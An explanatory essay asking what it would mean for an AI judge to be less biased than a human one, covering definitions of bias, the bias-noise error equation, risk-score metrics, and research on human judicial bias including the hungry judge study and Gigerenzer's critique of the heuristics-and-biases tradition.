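# What it would mean for an AI judge to be less biased than a human one

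## What the claim says and what counts as bias

An AI judge is an automated system that decides a legal case or advises the person who decides it. American courts and parole boards have used simple versions since at least the 1990s, mostly formulas that estimate how likely someone is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Newer systems read the parties' documents and draft a decision with reasons. People favor such systems for their cost and speed, among other reasons. A common argument is that they are less biased, because a human judge gets tired, feels sympathy and may discriminate, while a machine applies the same rule to everybody.

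In *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a contributor to Wolters Kluwer's legal blogs doubts the usual view that a language model (an AI system that has learned from text), given the facts and the applicable rules, will return a decision quickly and cheaply, with none of an individual arbitrator's quirks. The contributor first asks which model the parties are supposed to use. In *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future*, the American Arbitration Association, a private provider of dispute resolution, argues that people trust human deciders whose reasoning they cannot see, although a carefully designed AI system can be easier to audit. That may well be right, but an auditor still needs to know what counts as bias.

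### Three kinds of AI judge and two roles

The simplest kind is a points-based risk score. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts consult when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, combines nine factors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice, reports that its designers seem to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. The maker of COMPAS, a better-known commercial product, discloses little about how it works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum.

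A machine-learned predictor also estimates a risk, but the software searches the data for the formula that predicts best, and the result can be much too complex to write on a card. The only real-world case of advanced machine learning in criminal risk assessment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify is the Pennsylvania parole board's random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees. They suggest that such models are rare because they are opaque and because they gain most from rich data such as text or images, whereas a criminal record reduces to a few entries like age and past charges.

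The third kind, a language model, differs from the other two in a way that matters for measuring bias. Researchers can check a risk score's prediction against what a defendant does after release, but no later event shows whether a language model's contract award was legally correct.

Any of these systems can either advise a person who then decides or make the decision itself. Advising is by far the more common role. In criminal risk assessment, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, a human makes the final decision. Language models have started to advise judges too. A federal appellate judge asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and acknowledged doing so in writing, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner.

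The most developed example of a language model in an advisory role is the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. The association launched it on November 3, 2025, for two-party construction disputes argued only on paper (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*). Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with experts' help, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025). The association now also offers it for commercial cases, according to its product page, *AI Arbitrator*.

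Both parties must agree to use the AI arbitrator. They submit their claims, evidence and legal authorities, the software summarizes them, and the parties correct the summaries. The software then analyzes the key issues and drafts an award, but the parties don't see the analysis or the draft. A human arbitrator reviews both, revises them where necessary, and signs and issues the award. *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026) distinguishes this process from the association's Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a non-binding mock decision to plan with.

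The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both parties must consent. The association advertises cases that are 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, and calls these early results. These figures don't measure bias, and Quinn Emanuel was already quoting nearly the same ones in May, so they are unlikely to have been based on many finished cases at that point.

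A machine that decides alone is harder to find. Horton (2024) wrote that some countries had begun to let AI systems resolve small claims, and argued that the practice would spread more easily in American forced arbitration, where a contract sends a consumer or worker to a private arbitrator instead of a court. But Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that an award made without any human cannot be enforced under the current US Federal Arbitration Act. By mid-2026, California had also moved closer to forbidding arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. In practice, it can be hard to separate AI that decides from AI that assists a human arbitrator. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award because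 of overreliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone would notice such reliance in an award without obvious errors.

### Bias as departure from a norm

Kelly (2022) argues in *Bias* that objectionable bias involves a systematic departure from a norm, meaning a standard of correctness. A reviewer in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates this with a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The court will sometimes fail because a witness misremembers or the evidence is faulty, and if those failures fall at random, the court is unreliable without being biased. If the judge believes that defendants of one race are probably guilty, the court is biased because its errors systematically go against those defendants.

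On this account, something is biased only relative to a standard. In Kelly's example, a woman who is convinced before trial that the defendant is guilty is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, make the same point about software. They define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard, so there are as many types of bias as there are types of standard: statistical, moral, legal and so on. A workforce that is 7.8% women, as aerospace engineering was in their data, deviates from the statistics of the general population. Deciding whether it also deviates from a moral standard requires further facts and a view of what that standard is.

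Whether an AI judge counts as biased can depend on the norm we choose, as an experiment in Posner's lecture shows. Human judges and AI models decided a war crimes appeal in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic. The defendant's character influenced the human judges at the margins but not the models, which followed the law. If law alone should decide, the humans showed a bias and the models did not. But many people think good judging leaves some room for fairness to the defendant, and by that norm the models go wrong systematically. Posner pointed out that law students are rigid in the same way, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

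A critic reviewing Kelly's *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* imagines a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and always calls the foul on the attacker when it belongs to the defender. He does this to both teams equally often. Kelly's account counts him as biased because he departs systematically from the rules, but most people would call him incompetent. Kelly anticipates such cases, including systematic mistakes in long division, and replies that he is offering an "explication". An explication keeps the theoretically useful core of a concept and may depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases. He also relies on a distinction between pejorative and neutral senses of "bias", which Berker (2025) rejects in *Comments on Kelly*.

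Like the referee, a machine can easily get a rule wrong and apply the wrong rule to everyone with perfect consistency. But an error that hurts each team about equally often is different from one that always hurts the same side. A sentencing formula that is always too harsh hurts the defendant every time, and "biased" seems a fair word for it. In what follows, bias means a systematic departure from a norm, in one direction, across many cases.

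People use "bias" for three different complaints about judges and often confuse them. The first is statistical bias, where decisions are too high or too low on average. The second is the influence of factors that should make no difference under the governing law. The third is unequal treatment of groups. A judge who is severe when tired and lenient when rested may hand out sentences that are correct on average, and treat every ethnic group the same, while fatigue, a legally irrelevant factor, still affects each decision.

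Removing one kind of bias can even cause another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that a risk tool that ignores sex may overpredict reoffending by women, because it treats them like men with similar records. Someone who regards sex as an irrelevant factor will approve of leaving it out, but the result is a statistical bias against women. Danks and London describe this as a forced choice between using the forbidden information, which violates the legal standard, and dropping it, which violates the statistical one. They also imagine developers who deliberately train a healthcare algorithm on unrepresentative data because representative data would perpetuate an unjust status quo. In *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias*, Stinson (2022) takes up the claim that algorithms themselves cannot be biased and argues that statistical bias can result in morally important bias.

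### What "less biased" leaves out

The claim "The AI is less biased than a human judge" is therefore incomplete until the speaker names the norm, the cases, the human baseline (the measured performance of the judges being compared with the AI) and the weight given to each kind of error.

The cases matter because a system can be unbiased in one population and biased in another. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car that learned to drive only in Pittsburgh. It may have no bias relative to Pittsburgh's traffic, but it has a lot relative to the whole country's because it has picked up local habits. The AI Arbitrator learned from construction awards and now takes commercial cases, so a finding that it was unbiased on construction cases would have to be established again for commercial ones. The awards it learned from were also made by human arbitrators. If those arbitrators tended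 to favor, say, contractors over owners, a system that imitated them perfectly would be unbiased relative to past practice but biased relative to the law.

The association says in *AI Arbitrator: Guardrails and Oversight* (2026) that it evaluates the system's performance to "identify potential bias", but it names no norm or baseline there. So a reader cannot tell whether a finding of no bias would mean that the drafts match what experienced arbitrators would have written, that owners and contractors win equally often, or something else.

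Bias is also harder to assess when the AI advises a human arbitrator. Kelly observes that a whole can be unbiased even if its parts are biased, as when two partisan lawyers argue before a neutral court. Similarly, a slanted draft and an alert arbitrator may together produce either a sound award or a slanted one, so evidence about the draft alone doesn't show whether the award is biased.

### Bias, noise and total error

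The baseline and the weights are easier to see with numbers. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), separate bias from what they call noise: unwanted scatter, or different decisions in cases that people should decide alike. They combine the two in an error equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how widely they spread around that average. To derive the equation, we can write each error as the average error *b* plus that decision's deviation *d*, so its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². The deviations average to zero, so averaging the squares over all decisions removes the middle term and leaves the bias squared plus the noise squared.

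Suppose the right sentence for a certain crime is 36 months. Human judges who see the case give 38 months on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Their bias is 2 months and their noise is 10, so their mean squared error is 2² + 10² = 104. A machine always gives 42 months. Its bias is 6 months and its noise is zero, so its mean squared error is 36. The machine is more accurate than the judges, even though its bias is three times as large.

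Whether defendants should prefer the machine because it "makes about a third of the error" depends on which errors they mind. Squaring the errors gives large misses more weight (a 20-month error counts four times as much as a 10-month one) and treats a sentence that is too long as no worse than one that is too short. If the human sentences follow a bell curve, about 56% of them miss by more than the machine's six months, which favors the machine. But about 42% of defendants before the human judges get less than 36 months, and none do before the machine. If only months of undeserved prison count, the human judges do better, with an average of 5.1 per defendant against the machine's 6.

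The comparison depends just as much on the human judges. If they were more uniform, with the same average of 38 but a standard deviation of 3, their error would be 4 + 9 = 13, well below the machine's 36. With these averages, the machine has the lower error only if the judges' standard deviation exceeds about 5.7 months. So the same machine could have a lower error than the judges in one courthouse and a higher error than those in another.

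The machine's kind of error has an advantage. Once someone knows about a constant six-month excess, they can subtract it, and there is no comparable correction for scatter. Statisticians sometimes accept bias on purpose for a similar reason. Danks and London mention estimators that are biased by design because they vary less on small samples. But the excess has to be known before anyone can subtract it. Noise can be measured by having several judges decide the same file, even if nobody knows the correct answer. Bias, in the sense of the equation, can't be computed without the correct sentence, which is 36 in the example, and no one can look that number up for real cases.

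A machine can also treat groups unequally and still have no bias under the equation. Suppose 36 months is the right sentence for every defendant, but a second machine gives 30 months to one half and 42 to the other, according to their ethnic group. Its average is 36, so by the formula it has no bias, a noise of 6, and a total error of 36, the same as the machine that always gives 42. The second machine is still biased in the ordinary sense, but the discrimination appears only when someone calculates the average error for each group separately.

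### Measuring yes-or-no predictions

Prison sentences are measured in months, but risk scores are usually converted into one of two labels, high risk or low risk, and errors in these labels have their own terms. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 defendants, all of whom are released, so every outcome is known.

| | Rearrest | No rearrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 200 | 200 | 400 |
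| Passed as low risk | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the group in which the outcome occurs, here 300 of 1,000, or 30%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people who were not rearrested whom the tool wrongly flagged, here 200 of 700, or about 29%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people who were rearrested whom the tool wrongly passed, here 100 of 300, or about 33%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of people labeled high-risk who were rearrested, here 200 of 400, or 50%. The 29% and the 50% both involve the same 200 mistaken flags, and it is easy to quote one when you mean the other.

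*Calibration* applies to the probabilities behind the labels. A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual rates, so that about 30% of people with a score of 30% have the outcome. The tool in the table would be calibrated if it had given everyone in the top row a score of 50% and everyone in the second row 17%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report any measure of calibration.

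Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is a poor way to compare judges because it treats all mistakes alike. The tool gets 700 of 1,000 defendants right, but a rule that flagged nobody would too. Suppose a human judge, looking at the same defendants, wrongly flags 150 and wrongly passes 150. The judge also makes 300 mistakes, so the ranking of the three depends on how much each kind of mistake counts. If flagging a harmless person is twice as bad as missing a rearrest, the tool gets 500 penalty points, the judge 450, and the rule that flags nobody 300. If missing a rearrest is twice as bad, the order reverses, with 400 points for the tool, 450 for the judge, and 600 for the rule that flags nobody.

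Setting the tool's cutoff requires the same judgment. A model produces a probability, say 35%, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as high risk. A lower cutoff flags more people, which raises the false positive rate and lowers the false negative rate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative rather than empirical, and a court cannot settle it by collecting more data about defendants. Analysts can also calculate all of these measures separately for each ethnic group or sex, but when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool generally cannot make every measure equal across them at once.

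## Measuring how biased human judges are

Anyone who claims that an AI judge is less biased than a human one needs to measure how biased human judges are. Since the correct decision is usually unknown, researchers pick a fact that shouldn't matter and check whether decisions change with it. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, a review covering four occupations, notes that research on judges relies mainly on experiments with hypothetical cases and studies of court records.

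In a vignette experiment, researchers write two versions of a hypothetical case that differ in a single fact, such as the defendant's race, and randomly assign each judge one version to read. With enough judges, the two groups will be alike in everything else, so a clear gap between their decisions must come from that fact. The researchers don't need to know the right decision, only that it is the same for both versions. These experiments are less realistic than a trial because the judges read a few pages, hear no lawyers and send nobody to prison. They can therefore show that a fact can sway judges, but not how often it does so in court.

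Court records contain real decisions, but simple comparisons between groups of defendants can mislead. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) cites a meta-analysis of 71 sentencing studies in which black defendants consistently received harsher sentences than white ones. The paper also points out that prosecutors and probation officers treat black defendants more harshly, so judges may be responsible for only part of the gap.

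A natural experiment partly solves this problem. When a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge gets about the same mix of cases, so differences in their outcomes that are too large to be chance come from the judges. The method can't detect a bias that all the judges share, because that bias affects every courtroom equally. It also fails if the assignment only looks random.

### Experiments on sitting judges

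Experiments have found large anchoring effects in judges' decisions. Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave judges a case in which the plaintiff mentioned a court TV show where someone like her had won $415,300. Those judges awarded eight times as much as judges who read the case without that remark. In another experiment, municipal judges fined a nightclub three times as much when it was called Club 11,866 as when it was called Club 58. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that a roll of the dice affected the sentences German judges chose in a hypothetical case.

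Rachlinski and Wistrich, a law professor and a federal magistrate judge, ran many of these experiments, but there is also evidence from real sentencing. Judges' decisions closely follow prosecutors' recommendations, but this alone proves little because both may be based on the same facts. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) separated the influence of a recommendation from that of the facts by studying sentencing recommendations that contained calculation errors. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that the mistaken recommendations influenced sentences as much as the accurate ones.

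The evidence on hindsight is more mixed. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was predictable all along, and in several experiments judges had trouble ignoring what they knew about later events. But they largely avoided this mistake when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for a search, even though the question seems likely to invite it. Judges gave about the same answers when they knew the search had turned up incriminating evidence as when they were deciding on a warrant in advance. Rachlinski and Wistrich think judges answer this question from case law rather than by estimating a probability. If so, clear rules can protect a human judge from a bias that the same judge shows elsewhere.

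Judges also find it hard to disregard evidence they have excluded. A group of Arizona trial judges read about a sexual assault case, and 49% convicted. Others read the same case with an additional statement about the complainant's sexual habits, which state law bars from the trial. Most correctly ruled the statement inadmissible, but only 20% of the judges who excluded it convicted.

Sympathy has similar effects. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) describes its experiments as the first to test with real judges whether feelings about litigants influence decisions. One experiment used two versions of a case about an undocumented immigrant, who had entered the United States either to earn money for a sick daughter or to hunt down a rogue member of a drug cartel. The judges interpreted the law on forgery more favorably for the parent, although the legal question was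 the same. Spamann and Klöhn also found that a litigant's character swayed federal judges. In a pollution case, Minnesota judges set median punitive damages of $1 million against a defendant from their own state and $1.75 million against one from Wisconsin. The effect was smaller when the experiment was repeated in New Jersey and Ohio.

Experiments on race give less consistent results. White judges treated black and white defendants alike when the file clearly identified the defendant's race, but when it only hinted at race, disparities appeared that were related to the judges' implicit attitudes, meaning how readily they associated black people with negative concepts. In a battery case, white judges convicted black and white defendants at similar rates, between 73% and 80%, while black judges convicted 92% of white defendants and 50% of black defendants. An experiment with bankruptcy judges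 found no effect of race. Judges who notice that a study is about race may take special care, so the null results with openly stated race are weak evidence about how judges behave in ordinary cases.

### Differences between judges in court records

Immigration courts are the standard example of judges who disagree. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues (2007) found that some American immigration judges grant asylum in a high percentage of cases while others almost never do. Similarly, Hong studied transcripts of 35,105 parole hearings for people serving life sentences in California and found that the outcome depended significantly on which commissioner heard the case, even after controlling for relevant case facts.

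Differences in grant rates can understate how much judges disagree. Suppose one judge grants 80% of applications and a colleague with the same mix of cases grants 20%. If both had decided the same 100 applications, they would have disagreed on at least 60, and on more if the colleague had granted any that the first judge denied. Two judges who each grant half of their cases could disagree about every case despite having identical grant rates.

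Random assignment can also reveal racial bias indirectly. Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2012) studied trial courts in Cook County, Illinois, and found that the gap between black and white defendants' sentences was much bigger for some judges than for others. The judges drew their defendants from the same pool, so differences between the defendants can't explain why the gap varied, and some judges must have treated race differently from their colleagues. But we can't tell from this method what the correct gap would be, or whether the judges with the smallest gap were unbiased.

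Without random assignment, the measured bias can depend on what the researchers control for. *Access to Justice via Parole*, a study of 2,361 Israeli parole cases, found that minority prisoners were significantly less likely to get parole, but only when the analysis adjusted for other differences between the cases.

In a much larger test, *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, Ash and colleagues used more than five million Indian criminal cases from 2010 to 2018 to check whether defendants do better before a judge who shares their gender or religion. On average they didn't, though the paper is sometimes miscited as proof that judges favor their own group. The estimate was precise enough to rule out effects as large as those in most earlier studies. This is good evidence against in-group favoritism in those courts, but not evidence that they treat everyone equally. If Hindu and Muslim judges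 both convicted Muslims five percentage points too often, a Muslim defendant would do no better before a Muslim judge, and the study would find no in-group bias.

Some errors depend on the order of cases. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found negative autocorrelation in asylum decisions, meaning that a decision tends to be the opposite of the one before it. After a few grants in a row, judges become more likely to deny the next applicant, even though the cases are unrelated. The likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance should even out quickly. A judge who grants half of all applications should expect three cases in a row to come out the same way a quarter of the time, but such a run feels wrong, so the judge leans toward the opposite decision in the next case.

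### The hungry judge

A study of Israeli parole boards has become a standard argument for AI in courts. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) counted more than 1,400 citations of it and found it in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces about AI and law. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, answered worries about biased algorithms by pointing out that judges are biased too and rule less favorably just before lunch.

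In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. A morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions. At the start of a session, the judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggest that making one decision after another tires judges, who then make the easier choice of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Favorable rulings did take more work, averaging 7.4 minutes compared with 5.2 for unfavorable ones, and the written decisions were nearly twice as long.

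This reading requires that the order of cases was effectively random. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was, because the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the judge chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The pattern also remained when they controlled for the severity of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonment and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation program to go to.

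Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each session. In their data, prisoners without a lawyer won 15% of the time and those with one won 35%. They also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented the strongest cases first. On these figures, having a lawyer can account for at most 20 points of the 65-point drop over a session, and only if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no late one did. That is still enough for the order of cases to matter.

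Danziger and colleagues replied that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings after they took lawyers into account. But Chatziathanasiou notes that they didn't report whether the effect had shrunk, and that they had data on which prison the prisoners came from for only five of the 50 days.

In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) showed that a judge who never tires could produce a similar curve. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favorable ruling, and made the favorable ones take longer, as they did in the real data. His simulated judge works for about an hour at a time and takes her break early if the next case looks too long to finish before it.

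Suppose the judge has five minutes left before her break. Only 12% of favorable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavorable ones. Since unfavorable cases are also more common, only about 13% of the cases she can still hear are favorable, instead of the usual 36%. The longer case she put off comes first after the break and is more likely than average to be favorable, so the rate of favorable rulings jumps back up. The judge has decided every case correctly, and the only harm to prisoners is a short delay.

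The simulation assumes that the judge can estimate how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. But Glöckner found a smaller drop, of about 15 points, even without that assumption. The original analysis left out the last 5% of cases in each session. Favorable rulings tend to take longer, so they are more likely to run up against the break, and the cutoff removes more of them than unfavorable ones. The cutoff produced the smaller drop in a simulation where each ruling also tended slightly to resemble the one before.

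Glöckner estimates that scheduling could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, but he doesn't think it explains everything. He has trouble explaining why the first prisoners of the day did so well, since judges are unlikely to put cases off overnight. He also finds the original effect suspiciously large. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to nearly two standard deviations, whereas a replication of mental fatigue experiments in 23 laboratories found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. The psychologist Daniel Lakens also doubts the size of the effect, arguing that if hunger affected people this much, society would fall into minor chaos every day before lunch.

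Two members of the original team have since studied new records from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) examined 804 parole rulings and found that the chance of release fell from about 60% to around 30% within a session. With controls, each additional place in the queue lowered the chance by 1.4 percentage points. Prisoners heard later were less likely to have lawyers, as the critics had said, but this didn't account for the pattern, and the other 11 characteristics the team checked didn't vary with position. The team also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that scheduling was the main cause.

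Prisoners in the new data who came later in a session also returned to prison more often after release, which is still a reason for caution. Meier and colleagues conclude that being denied parole makes people more likely to reoffend, but we would see the same pattern if riskier prisoners tended to come later and the judges noticed. Their main estimate implies that parole lowers a borderline prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, although the return rates of prisoners who got parole and those who didn't differ by only about 13 points. They suggest that borderline prisoners may benefit unusually strongly, which is possible, but such a large effect makes me less sure that the order was random.

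Chatziathanasiou concluded in 2022, from the evidence then available, that there was no hungry judge effect. That now looks too strong, since newer data suggest that some decline within sessions is real. His other conclusion, that the study shouldn't motivate the use of AI in courts, holds up better. He imagines Israeli legislators handing parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, and warns that they would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem. Glöckner's simulation supports this second conclusion, because its judge is in effect a flawless machine, and a real machine with the same schedule would produce the same falling curve. If fatigue is the cause, more breaks would be a much cheaper remedy. Chatziathanasiou also worries about trust in the courts, and reports that far-right populists in Germany have used the study to demand less money for judges and harsher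 sentences.

### What the human baseline supports

The best-established findings are that irrelevant numbers and inadmissible evidence sway judges in experiments, and that outcomes in some courts depend heavily on who decides. There is good evidence of racial bias in some judges and some courts, but its size varies too much for a single figure to describe "the human judge". The evidence that hunger affects judges' decisions is weak, as is the evidence for some other effects of mood. For instance, Eren and Mocan found that Louisiana judges gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. Rachlinski and Wistrich find this disturbing but puzzling, because the effect appeared only for black juveniles and lasted all week, and the analysis didn't account for judges having suspended many of the sentences.

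None of this shows what share of real cases judges get wrong. Rachlinski and Wistrich say that no study provides a usable estimate, and that the research probably makes judges look worse than they are because scholars look for failings.

Much of what the studies find is noise. The gambler's fallacy helps some applicants and hurts others, depending on how the previous case was decided. An arbitrary number can push a judgment up or down. A strict judge is biased, but if a colleague is lenient, their court may be right on average, though inconsistent. Other effects don't cancel out. A prosecutor's recommendation usually pushes sentences up, and racial bias consistently hurts the same group.

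The noise is hard to measure. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which uses half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, proposes using the unpredictability of decisions to measure the combined effect of irrelevant influences. But a decision can also be unpredictable because the judge knew something relevant that isn't in the records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish such information, for example a defendant's expression of remorse, from real noise such as fatigue. A statistical model based only on the records can't separate the two, so the unexplained variation may overstate the noise.

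A fixed formula would remove the differences between judges, because it gives the same answer for the same facts in every courtroom, but it might not remove a bias that the judges share, especially if it was built from their decisions. The research on human judges is therefore better evidence that a machine would be consistent than that it would be unbiased.

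## Deciding whether a mental shortcut is a bias

To test judges for bias, researchers have to assume that some fact should make no difference to the decision, or that some rule gives the right answer. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks his colleagues often make the wrong assumption and then mistake good judgment for bias. If he is right, the case for AI judges is weaker than a long list of human biases suggests, because some of the supposed errors a machine would remove are not errors.

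Gigerenzer's research program, ecological rationality, holds that a way of thinking is rational if it works in the environment where people use it, even if it departs from the textbook rules of logic and probability. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) traces the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors. The program's main opponent is the heuristics-and-biases tradition, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the 1970s. That tradition is best known for cataloging the mistakes that heuristics, or mental shortcuts, cause.

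### The bias bias

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, defines the "bias bias" as a tendency to see systematic biases where people make only random errors or no verifiable errors. He suggests that some researchers have a motive to find bias, and gives Exxon as an example. After an Alaskan jury awarded $5.3 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the company quietly funded experiments with mock juries, then argued on appeal that jurors are generally incapable of deciding punitive damages. But experiments can be sound no matter who pays for them, so his three technical explanations matter more.

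Small samples behave differently from large ones. Most people think a tossed coin is more likely to produce heads-heads-tails (HHT) than HHH. Psychologists called this a fallacy, because any particular result of three tosses has a probability of one in eight. But if someone tosses the coin four times, HHT is more likely than HHH to appear somewhere in the sequence. Of the 16 equally likely sequences, four contain HHT and only three contain HHH, because HHHH contains it twice. Over 20 tosses, the chance of seeing HHHT at least once is about 75%, compared with about 50% for HHHH. People who have watched longer sequences may have learned something true about them.

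Gigerenzer agrees that the gambler's fallacy is a real mistake, so his critique doesn't apply to the finding that asylum judges lean toward denial after a run of grants.

The coin example shows how easily someone could find such a pattern by accident. Six of the 16 sequences have two heads in a row with at least one toss still to come. If we calculate how often another head follows in each of the six and average the results, we get about 42%, although the coin is fair. A researcher who did the same with many short runs of asylum decisions would conclude that judges avoid a third grant, even if the judges decided every case independently. The distortion shrinks as the runs get longer. Gilovich and colleagues overlooked it in their 1985 study of basketball, which concluded that players don't have hot streaks. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the distortion, they found that players' shooting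 improved by 11 percentage points during a streak.

Random error can also look systematic. In 1978, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 39 students how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. The students guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, and the usual explanation was that vivid dangers are easier to remember. Hertwig and colleagues (2005) repeated the study and also grouped the causes by people's guesses instead of by the true figures. When people guessed that a cause killed 10 to 100 Americans a year, the true figure was about 50 to 500, so they now seemed to underestimate rare risks. Both patterns appear whenever the guesses are about as spread out as the true figures but match them imperfectly. For the same reason, very tall fathers are, on average, taller than their sons, and very tall sons are, on average, taller than their fathers.

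Gigerenzer's argument undermines the explanation for the students' error, but their guesses for rare causes were still too high on average. The error doesn't show that people have a special tendency to inflate rare dangers, because anyone who knows little about each cause and guesses near the middle will make the same error.

He makes a similar argument about overconfidence. In typical experiments, people who say they are 100% certain are right about 90% of the time, and random error in their confidence ratings can account for most or all of the gap. But if a judge with this record jails a defendant because she is certain he will flee, the defendant has a one-in-ten chance of being jailed by mistake, whether the cause is overconfidence or noise. The cause matters for fixing the problem, because averaging several judges' estimates would reduce noise but wouldn't help if they were all overconfident.

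Gigerenzer's other explanation is that researchers mistake intelligent inferences for logical errors. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Program A will save 200 of them, while Program B has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose A. When the description of A says instead that 400 people will die, most choose B, although only the wording has changed.

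But the description of A doesn't mention the other 400 people, and many readers take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. Gigerenzer reports that when researchers stated both outcomes, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", the effect disappeared in one study after another.

Judges often have to make inferences of this kind. A probation officer can write that a defendant attended eight of his ten hearings or that he missed two. A judge who finds the first version reassuring may be correctly inferring that the officer has a favorable opinion of the defendant. That inference is less sensible when a prosecutor chose the words, because prosecutors argue for one side. It also can't explain why rolling dice affected the sentences German judges chose, since dice carry no information about the defendant.

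### Mistakes that are easy to correct

Gigerenzer accepts that people make mistakes, and some of his best-known experiments show how to correct one. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who have it but also gives a false alarm for 10% of those who don't. Most people can't work out how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill. The problem gets much easier with what Gigerenzer calls natural frequencies, which are simple counts of people. Out of 100 people, 10 have the disease and nine of them test positive. Of the 90 healthy people, nine also test positive. So half of the 18 people who test positive are ill.

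When Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 160 gynecologists a problem of this kind about mammograms, only 21% got it right. After learning to translate the percentages into counts, 87% did. In another experiment, a two-hour course raised college students' success rate from 10% to 90%, and the rate was just as high three months later.

A judge could make the same mistake with a risk score by assuming that a 10% false positive rate means a flagged defendant is 90% likely to reoffend. A court could probably prevent many of these mistakes by reporting counts instead of rates, which is much simpler than replacing the judge with an AI.

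### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that ignoring information can sometimes make judgments more accurate as well as faster. If so, a judge who considers more relevant facts will not always decide better.

Their argument depends on what happens when someone learns a rule from a limited number of cases. A flexible rule can fit the cases closely, but some of what it fits is accidental. If the only three redheads in the sample all missed court, a flexible enough rule will treat red hair as a warning sign. With a different sample, the same method would produce a different rule. Statisticians call this instability variance, and the expected error of a prediction is:

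expected squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable error

The last term is the unpredictability that no rule can remove, so we can leave it out when comparing two rules. The equation looks like the error equation for judges, but scatter here means how much the rule would vary from sample to sample, rather than how much decisions vary across similar cases.

Suppose a flexible rule has a bias of 0 and a variance of 9, so its error is 0² + 9 = 9. A simple rule has a bias of 2 because it ignores most of the facts, but its variance is only 1, so its error is 2² + 1 = 5. The simple rule predicts better despite being biased, but its advantage shrinks as data is added. Variance typically halves when the number of cases doubles, so with twice as many cases the errors would be 4.5 for the flexible rule and 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 for the simple one. With more data than that, the flexible rule predicts better.

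This may be a better defense of human judges than it first appears. A judge who has decided thousands of bail cases has never seen how the people she jailed would have behaved if released, so she has fewer outcomes to learn from than cases she has decided.

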